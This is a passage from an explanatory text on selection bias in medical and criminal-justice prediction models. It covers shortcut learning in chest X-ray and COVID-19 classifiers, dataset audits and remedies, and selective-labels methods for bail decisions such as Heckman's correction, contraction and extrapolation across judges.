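A hospital that trains a model on its own patients usually cannot draw a random sample of the country. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, settle for a more modest goal, an upper limit on how badly the model would perform in the wider population. They divide the variables that drive selection into two groups. For the first, such as age and income, the developer has data from the target population. For the second, such as disability, the developer has only the population mean and variance. The bound is

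target loss ≤ average over the training data of (w × φ × loss)

Here w is the usual weight for the first group of variables, and the factor φ accounts for the second group by using the worst case. Suppose that, among people of a certain income, 30% of disabled people and 10% of others have heart disease, and nobody knows how many of the target population with that income are disabled. The true rate of heart disease in this income group is then between 10% and 30%. The bound weights the model's loss on people with heart disease by 30% and its loss on people without it by 90%. Each weight is the highest share that group could have, so the weights add to more than 100% and the bound is at least as high as the true loss, whatever the share of disabled people.

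The proof requires that, once all the selection variables are taken into account, neither the outcome nor the other inputs influence who is recorded. It also requires that the training data satisfy the overlap condition and that the loss is never negative. In practice, the developer also has to find the second group of variables. The paper offers a procedure that looks for those needed to make the weighted training data match the known population means and variances.

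In tests with simulated selection from 255,612 participants in All of Us, the American research cohort, the bound was at least as high as the true loss 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the next best method, weighting on the first group of variables alone. The bound was tight enough to be useful, exceeding the true log loss (a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities) by 0.06 on average. Liu and colleagues then tested it on a real case, using models trained on emergency patients from one Boston hospital, with All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the loss they measured. But All of Us also consists of people who chose to enrol, so this does not establish how the models would do in the country as a whole.

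The bound can be too low when its assumptions fail. In the simulations this happened mainly with small samples and strong selection, when some kinds of patient hardly appeared in the training data. The first assumption is harder to defend in a hospital. The search for selection variables excludes the outcome by design, yet patients are in an emergency department's records because they were ill enough to go there. If the disease that the model predicts brought them in, the outcome has influenced the selection, and the bound may be lower than the true loss.

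## Chest X-rays from several hospitals: models that learn the source instead of the disease

Developers often pool images from several hospitals to cover a wider range of patients than one hospital can provide. But hospitals differ both in how ill their patients are and in how their images look, so a model can predict disease partly by recognising where an image came from. Traces of the hospital in the image then act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

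*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care 3,807. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Labelling added to the gap because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two datasets.

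### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone

The researchers evaluated their models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On a test set that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai images, a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, had an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the others. If we draw one pneumonia image and one other image at random, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, and the rule ranks all of those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from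 the same hospital, so they tie and count half, which brings the total to 0.86.

Zech and colleagues then trained neural networks on the images themselves and tested them on patients whose X-rays had played no part in training.

| AUC by test set | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
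| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931 on the mixture but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help rank patients within that hospital, so the extra accuracy on the mixture probably came from telling the hospitals apart. At Indiana the score fell to 0.815. The single-hospital models did no better there, but the differences between the three models are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. The pooled model's test score greatly overstated how well it would work at a new hospital, though that doesn't necessarily make it a bad model.

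A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that radiographers use to mark the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Training on a single hospital's data would not have avoided the problem, because another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

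### An experiment that isolates the cause

The drop at Indiana could have had other explanations, such as healthier patients or different labelling. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The researchers varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

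| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two familiar hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and NIH, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the model did about equally well on images from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. As the difference in prevalence grew, the model's score on familiar hospitals rose and the gap between the two scores widened. Dataset size, network design and the mix of hospitals can't explain this pattern, because they were the same in every cohort. Peculiarities of Mount Sinai's images can't explain it either, because the same thing happened when most of the cases came from NIH instead.

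The experiment shows that a link between source and disease inflates test scores at familiar hospitals, but it only suggests that the link also makes the model worse elsewhere. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the 95% intervals there were wide and overlapped, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the model trained on the most uneven cohort.

### COVID-19: one source for the sick, another for the healthy

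In 2020 many research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Several had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, an extreme version of the uneven cohorts above. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, which an online repository had gathered from scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their model did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

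The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Without that restriction, the drop could have reflected a difference in what "positive" meant. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. The drop also remained with simpler models.

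They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, and the negative image's rose by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appear in positive ones, raised its predicted odds about 700-fold.

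A model can still learn the source after the markers are removed. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped every image to the lungs before training. A model trained on German images of COVID-19 and NIH images of other pneumonia had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model usually rated COVID-19 patients as less likely to have the disease than patients with other pneumonia. When both groups of training images came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. The model did better on outside images, but one group's training images still came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

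### Shortcuts that survive external validation

External validation, which means testing a model on data from a source not used in training, exposed all of these failures. It misses shortcuts that also hold at the new hospital, because the model still performs well there.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the hospitals they were trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a model that relies on sex will score above chance at both, even if it uses no sign of the disease. They also found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their two datasets. Since half the models' original performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the rest could come from such shortcuts,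 they concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected actual signs of COVID-19.

Some shortcuts come from routine medical care and therefore appear at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Testing such a model at a new hospital that also uses drains would not reveal the problem, but the model would be least reliable for patients who have not been treated yet. The remedy is to report results separately for patients with and without the suspected shortcut. This requires someone to have suspected the shortcut and recorded which patients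 have it.

Maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction can suggest what to look for, but they have limits. *Mask of Truth* points out, based on experiments with eye photographs, that a model may focus on the correct region of an image and still use the wrong feature within it.

### Drawing the diagram before collecting the data

All of this was predictable from how the images were collected. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) recommend reconstructing how the data were generated, then drawing a causal diagram that includes the equipment, the patients and the inclusion criteria.

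The procedure begins with the direction between image and label. If editing the image could have changed the label, as when a radiologist assigns the label by looking, the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy or a blood test, editing the image would change nothing, and the disease causes the image. The next step is to ask what differs between the training data and the intended use. Two differences matter most here:

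- Prevalence shift means that the disease is more or less common but looks the same. Weighting each case by P_use(y) / P_train(y), the ratio of its label's frequency in use to its frequency in training, corrects for it.
- Acquisition shift means that the same anatomy produces a different image because of the scanner or the settings.

In the diagram for the pneumonia data, one path runs from the hospital to the patient mix to pneumonia, and another runs from the hospital to the scanner to the image. The hospital is therefore a confounder that links the scanner's traces in the image to pneumonia. The diagram implies that a model can exploit those traces more when prevalence differs more between hospitals, and that this advantage will disappear at a hospital outside the training data. The five cohorts showed this pattern. In the COVID-19 data, the diagnosis determined which archive an image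 came from, so anything that distinguished the archives would predict the diagnosis perfectly. A developer could have drawn both conclusions from the diagram before downloading any images.

Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, apply the method to roadside cameras that detect wet roads. A camera's location affects both how often the road is wet and what the picture looks like, so location plays the same role as the hospital does in chest X-rays. They suggest resampling the images to weaken the link between location and wetness.

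But a diagram contains only what the people who draw it know. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the images that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and that the archive stored those images with black and white reversed. A diagram also doesn't show how strong each arrow is, so somebody has to measure that from the data.

### Auditing a dataset before training

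G-AUDIT is a procedure for making such measurements, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. It takes each recorded attribute A, such as the clinic, the year or the patient's sex, and calculates two numbers. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here MI stands for mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the most uneven pneumonia cohorts, not knowing whether a patient has pneumonia amounts to 0.286 bits of uncertainty, and learning the hospital removes 0.048 of them. In the balanced cohort it removes none. (G-AUDIT also rescales the figure and adjusts it for chance, so its published values are not in bits.)

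Detectability measures whether the attribute can be read from the input. The auditor splits the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict A from the images, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction, Â, for every case, and detectability is MI(A; Â). An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high. If a clinic treats sicker patients but its images look like those from other clinics, an image model can't use the clinic as a shortcut. Recognising a scanner doesn't help the model predict the disease if the two are unrelated.

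When the disease causes the image, the auditor has to calculate detectability separately for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise a network could predict the clinic from signs of the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT* (2023), using an earlier version of the method. They invented an attribute that left no mark on the images and assigned it more often to patients with malignant skin lesions. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance, but its detectability was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers took the diagnosis into account. When the label depends on the image instead, the auditor should not split by label, because the label may be a collider.

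Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
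| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most concerning attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. A network could infer the images' original height even after they had all been resized to the same dimensions, probably because that height is associated with a particular camera or clinic. An audit that covered only age, sex and skin colour would have missed this.

To estimate how much harm a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to malignancy with that utility, and tested the trained model on images where the link was reversed. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was fully visible and the link was completely reversed.

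They also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, labelled by whether the wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, the note's medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

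The audit cannot show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue, as age is for skin cancer. It also works only for recorded attributes, and image processing often isn't recorded. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, offer a way to test for processing differences without such records. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, the network could learn only the difference in contrast or sharpness. They then tested whether it could separate COVID-19 patients from others in existing datasets. In COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, its AUC was 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. In three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45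 and 0.56.

### Which remedies work, and when they fail

The surest remedy is matched collection, in which positive and negative cases come from the same hospitals, over the same period and under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on matched data from Henry Ford Health and another on COVIDx. The matched model had an AUC of 0.78 on new patients from its own hospitals and between 0.75 and 0.79 on three outside datasets. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the same outside datasets, so choosing by internal scores would have meant picking the model that did worse on outside data.

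If the data already exist, a developer can rebalance them, by repeating or weighting cases until the source no longer predicts the label. Another option is invariance training, which discourages the network from encoding the source at all. In its adversarial form, a second network tries to predict the source from the first network's internal representation, and training minimises

loss on the disease − λ × loss on the source

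so that the first network improves when the second one fails. The constant λ sets how much this matters.

Müller and Berens (2026) compared such methods on chest X-rays in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, using the patient's sex in place of the source. They chose the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. They tested the models on the ordinary test set and on one where the pattern was reversed.

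| AUC | Ordinary test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Penalty on distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Penalty on mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The two penalties split the representation into a part for the disease and a part for sex, and discourage statistical dependence between the two parts. How well this works evidently depends on the measure of dependence. Rebalancing is much simpler and did about as well on these images as the best of the more elaborate methods, although combining it with the distance-correlation penalty gave a clearer gain on eye scans.

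All of these methods rely on the 5% of images that break the pattern. To balance the data, each of those images has to count 19 times as much as each of the others. If q is the share of cases in which source and label match, and the cases otherwise divide evenly, Kish's effective sample size is 4q(1 − q) times the actual one. It is 19% of the actual size when q is 95%, 4% when q is 99%, and zero when q is 100%.

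At 100%, as in the COVID-19 datasets, rebalancing and reweighting both fail. There are no positive images from the negative source to repeat or reweight, so the overlap condition does not hold. Invariance training also fails, because the source and disease labels coincide for every image, so a representation that contains no information about the source can contain none about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of invariance methods. Developers can still erase differences they know about, for example by cropping, but they cannot use the data to check whether other differences remain.

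The remaining option is to collect the missing combinations of source and diagnosis. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried a partial version of this by training their model further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from an American dataset. Accuracy on those two sources improved, but each source had again supplied only one diagnosis. The model may therefore have just learned a new shortcut, and the researchers could not rule this out.

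The remedies have drawbacks even when they work. Rebalancing changes how common the disease appears to be, which Castro and colleagues classify as a prevalence shift, so the developer has to adjust the predicted probabilities afterwards. Invariance can also remove useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a hospital's identity may correlate with disease severity or how patients reach the hospital, as well as with artefacts.

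### Do large medical models still take shortcuts?

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on images from many sources, and adapt it to a task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that these models still clearly encode the source of an image, despite their varied training data. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models of blood-cell images and identified, with 99% to 100% accuracy, which of four scanners had produced an image. Accuracy in identifying the type of cell was lower, at 78% to 97%. The scanner was almost as easy to identify among cells of a single type, so differences in the mix of cells do not explain the result.

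*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cautions that being able to identify the scanner from a model's representation does not prove that the model's predictions depend on it. Models' errors provide stronger evidence. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models of tissue images and found that their mistakes about cancer type were attributable to images of other cancers from the same medical centre. Biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one model, and only slightly.

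*RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one disease to a normal chest X-ray and recorded how the predictions for other diseases changed. Adding a single disease shifted the predictions for others in all the models it tested, including the foundation models ElixrB and Ark+. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The generator could have caused some of these shifts if it also altered parts of the image that it should have left alone. The evidence on MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues found that pneumothorax detection using its representation had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier model. Confidence was higher for images with drains in a way that suggests a shortcut, but some of the drain labels were wrong.

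Training on more data seems to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust to differences between centres, though none was fully robust. Standardising the tissue stains and correcting the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres. For brain scans, *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that correction could reduce traces of the source without necessarily making the clinical signal clearer.

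Generated images may also help, because they can supply combinations of disease and source that the real data lack. The published version of *RoentMod* reports that adding edited X-rays to the training data generally improved accuracy, although models trained on much larger collections still did better on some outside datasets. The edited images also need an audit. When Zhang and colleagues applied their contrast detector to synthetic chest X-rays from a related generator, it separated them from real ones with accuracy equivalent to an AUC of 0.95. If a developer used such images mainly for one diagnosis, their contrast would become a new shortcut.

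## Bail decisions: outcomes recorded only for people who were released

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The law requires judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. Algorithms are already widely used in American criminal justice (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*), and many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts misconduct from the defendant's criminal history and current charge. Developers train the algorithms that produce these scores on past cases. But a defendant who waited for trial in jail had no chance to miss a court date, so the data include outcomes only for people whom judges released.

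Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only if an earlier decision-maker approved the case. Bail data are more informative than the Facebook survey in one respect, because courts record the charge and criminal history of every defendant. For detained defendants (S = 0), only the outcome Y is missing, so an analyst can adjust for recorded differences between them and released defendants. But the judge also saw things that are not in any database, such as whether the defendant seemed drunk or had family in the courtroom. If those impressions were accurate, the outcomes are missing not at random.

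Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Eighty of them have relatives in court and a job to go back to, and 20% of this group would miss a court date. The other twenty have nowhere to stay, and 60% of them would miss one. A judge who notices this releases the eighty and detains the twenty. A model trained on the released defendants learns that this record carries a 20% risk, but the true figure is 28%. Testing the model on other released defendants will not expose the error, because the same judge selected them. If the judge had detained twenty people at random instead, the model would have learned the correct 28%. The error therefore grows as judges get better at spotting risks that the records omit.

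### Heckman's correction: modelling the judge's choice

Heckman's two-step correction models the decision to release along with the outcome:

release if γ·Z + u > 0

Y = β·X + e

Here X holds the inputs of the risk score, and Z holds everything recorded that affects release. The term u stands for what the judge saw and the data lack, and e for the part of misconduct that the inputs don't explain. If u and e follow a joint normal distribution, and u has variance 1, then among released defendants

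E(Y | X, Z, S = 1) = β·X + c × λ(γ·Z)

where c is the covariance of u and e. The function λ(t) is the normal density at t divided by the normal probability of a value below t. It equals the average of u among released defendants with a given record. When 90% of people with that record go free, λ is 0.20, so their release says little about them. When only half do, λ is 0.80, because a defendant with such a record probably had to impress the judge to get out.

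The analyst first fits the release equation to all defendants and calculates λ for each released one, then regresses Y on X and λ among the released. The coefficient on λ estimates c, which will be negative if judges are good at spotting reliable people. The analyst then predicts with β·X alone, which applies to everyone.

This works well only if Z contains something that affects release and has no other connection with misconduct. Without such a variable, λ is a function of the same inputs as β·X and is close to a straight line over the middle of its range, so the regression can barely separate the two. The result then depends on the exact curvature of the normal distribution, and nobody can check that normality holds for people whose outcomes are missing. The linear equation also fits a yes-or-no outcome badly, and the second normal model that analysts usually replace it with makes the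 result depend on normality even more. In bail cases, the judge who happened to be on duty is a good candidate for the variable Z needs.

### Contraction: comparing a lenient judge with a strict one

Defendants arrested at the same time and place in New York get a judge more or less by chance, and some judges release many more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such differences in release rates to compare a model with human judges. Its method, called contraction, doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes.

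In a hypothetical example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 22 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 miss one. A model trained on other cases then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk. Because all 90 were released, the records include what the ten riskiest did. If seven of them missed court, detaining those ten as well would have left 80 people released and 15 missed dates, compared with the strict judge's 17.

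| Per 100 defendants | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 22 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 17 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 80 | 15 |

The model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, even though both judges may have relied on impressions that were missing from the model's data. The comparison requires that defendants are assigned to judges at random and that each judge has enough cases for reliable counts.

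Contraction can only add detentions to those a lenient judge has already ordered. It cannot show what would happen if a model released one of the ten people the judge detained, so it cannot be used to evaluate release rates above 90%. The table also reflects the judge and the model working in sequence, and on its own the model might have detained a different twenty people.

The two judges' records can also be used to compare their numbers of mistakes, although the total for each remains unknown. A mistake here means releasing someone who misses court or detaining someone who would have turned up. Because defendants are assigned by chance, both judges get about the same number who would miss court. The strict judge's ten additional detentions prevented five missed dates, so the other five must have been of people who would have turned up, and the two judges made the same number of mistakes.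 Of the model's ten additional detentions, seven were right and three were wrong, so it made four fewer mistakes than either judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a general version of such comparisons and applied it to an experiment in Wisconsin that gave a judge the risk score only in randomly chosen cases. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes their method as an improvement on the heuristics in current use.

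### Simulated gains in New York

The best-known estimate of what a model could achieve is more optimistic. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used data on some 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the released defendants to predict who would miss court. This method adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They grouped judges by leniency and compared the model with the stricter groups, as in the example above.

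They also simulated a policy that ranked all defendants by predicted risk. It could either cut crime, in which they include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Contraction alone cannot produce these two figures, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the judges' private impressions contained no information about risk. When they repeated the simulation assuming that detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The figures estimate what might be possible if courts followed the ranking exactly, which judges seldom do.

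Judges may have aims other than the one the model predicts, and may care mostly about violent crime or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Judges may also overrule a score because they know something it leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this using differences between judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information. A court that removed all discretion would therefore lose the better decisions of a few judges.

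### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

A developer who wants to retrain the model needs the risk among all defendants, which contraction does not provide. In the example, 21.3% of the people released by the strict judge missed court, compared with 24.4% of those released by the lenient judge. The rate rises because a more lenient judge also releases people who seem less reliable. Plotting these rates against the judges' release rates and extending a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated risk of 27.6% among all defendants. This estimate implies that five or six of the ten people detained by the lenient judge would have missed court.

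*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applies this method to 268 New York judges, extrapolating separately for each race to an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. It estimates average misconduct risk at 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Among defendants whom judges actually released, the rates were 27.1% and 33.6%.

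The estimates imply that information judges saw but the data did not record had a large effect on whom they detained. About 28% of defendants stayed in jail. A regression fitted to released defendants predicts that about 39% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 30% of those who were released. The extrapolated averages imply that the true figure for detained defendants was over 60%. If that is right, recorded characteristics account for less than a third of the difference between the two groups.

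Arnold and colleagues used the same idea in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; journal version 2025) to build a corrected model from 567,687 cases. A linear regression depends on the data only through averages, such as the average of misconduct and the average of misconduct multiplied by a prior conviction. They estimated each average for each judge's released defendants and extrapolated it to a release rate of 100%. This let them calculate the regression for all defendants without assigning an outcome to any detained person.

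The correction lowered the model's mean squared error across all defendants by about 12.5%, from 0.24 to 0.21. Predicting a risk of 39%, roughly the overall average, for every defendant would also produce an error of about 0.24. By these estimates, the uncorrected model was scarcely more accurate than a constant prediction, although it would have looked acceptable among released defendants.

The correction barely changed discrimination, which the study defines as a difference in risk scores between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning what they would do if released. The uncorrected model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher, and the corrected model 2.7 points higher. The gap remained because recovering the missing outcomes changes the weight on each input but not the inputs themselves. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, Black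 defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction, which raised the risk score in both models.

Arnold and colleagues removed the gap by subtracting from each input the average racial difference among defendants with equal misconduct potential. Any linear model built on the adjusted inputs gives the two groups the same average score when their misconduct potential is equal. The corrected model's error was 12.1% lower than the uncorrected model's. A court might not be allowed to use the corrected model, because the adjustment explicitly uses race, which could count as unequal treatment under American law. The uncorrected model could also be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

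As with the Facebook survey, the selected data gave a poor estimate of the overall level but a much better estimate of the difference between groups. The 2021 study examined a machine-learning model that recommended release 7.9 points less often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential. An estimate from released defendants alone put this gap only 1.2 points lower.

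The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that defendants are assigned to judges at random within a given court and time. This is plausible here, because defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ noticeably between lenient and strict judges. The second is that judges influence misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also attached weaker conditions to release, misconduct would rise with leniency for a reason unrelated to whom they release.

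The third assumption concerns the shape of the curve between the most lenient judges, some of whom released at least 85% of defendants, and an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The corrected model's racial gap is 2.1 points if the researchers extrapolate along a straight line and 4.2 points if they use a quadratic curve. The accuracy gain also depends on this assumption, because the researchers used the same extrapolated averages to calculate both models' errors. Heckman's method has a similar weakness, but the extrapolation here covers a shorter distance, and a reader can see the pattern across judges on a graph.

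### Bounds when nothing identifies the answer

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these curves can still calculate the range of possible risks. The lenient judge in the example released 90 people, of whom 22 missed court. If none of the ten detained defendants would have missed court, the risk among all 100 is 22%. If all ten would have, it is 32%. The same calculation for the strict judge gives a range of 17% to 37%. Because the two caseloads are alike, the narrower range applies to both, and its width equals the share of defendants the lenient judge detained.

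Across New York, 22% of all defendants were released and committed misconduct, and another 28% were detained. Without using differences between judges, the share who would commit misconduct if everyone were released could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 50%. This range assumes nothing about how detained defendants would behave, but it is too wide for most decisions. Analysts can narrow it by adding an assumption, for example that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones with the same record, and at most twice as risky. Comparing the new range with the original shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

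Sometimes even the widest range is enough to settle a question. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an existing decision rule could be improved without making anyone worse off. They rate a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' selection rates (here, detention rates). A rule is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. When outcomes are missing, both the rule's position and the frontier are uncertain.

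They fill in every missing outcome in the way that most favours the existing rule. Suppose the rule detains everyone with a certain record, and the data include 100 such people. Judges released 70 of them, of whom 10 missed court. Assume that all 30 detained people would also have missed court. Detaining everyone is then correct for 40 people and wrong for 60, so releasing people with this record would be more accurate, whatever the 30 would really have done. If judges had released only 45, of whom 10 missed court, up to 65 of the 100 might have missed court if released, and the data could not show that the rule was wrong.

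Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if an existing rule is off the frontier even under these favourable assumptions, a single replacement rule lowers the error in both groups for every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the difference in selection rates. They also give a formula for it. This could matter in disputes under American employment law, where a selection procedure with unequal effects can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

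The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires that, for every kind of record, some people are known to have had each outcome. It also depends on the choice of fairness measure. The difference in selection rates can be calculated without knowing any outcomes, but the measure that Arnold and colleagues use compares people with the same misconduct potential, which is unknown for people who were detained. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, the paper's method can locate the frontier only by assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is hard to believe in a courtroom.

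### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All these methods try to recover what the court would have recorded if it had released everyone. But an arrest is only a proxy label for a crime. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so some of the recorded difference in risk between neighbourhoods, and between races, may come from policing. Filling in the missing arrests would reproduce that part of the difference. Arnold and colleagues call their outcome "objective" misconduct potential, but it includes new arrests, so this objection applies to it too.

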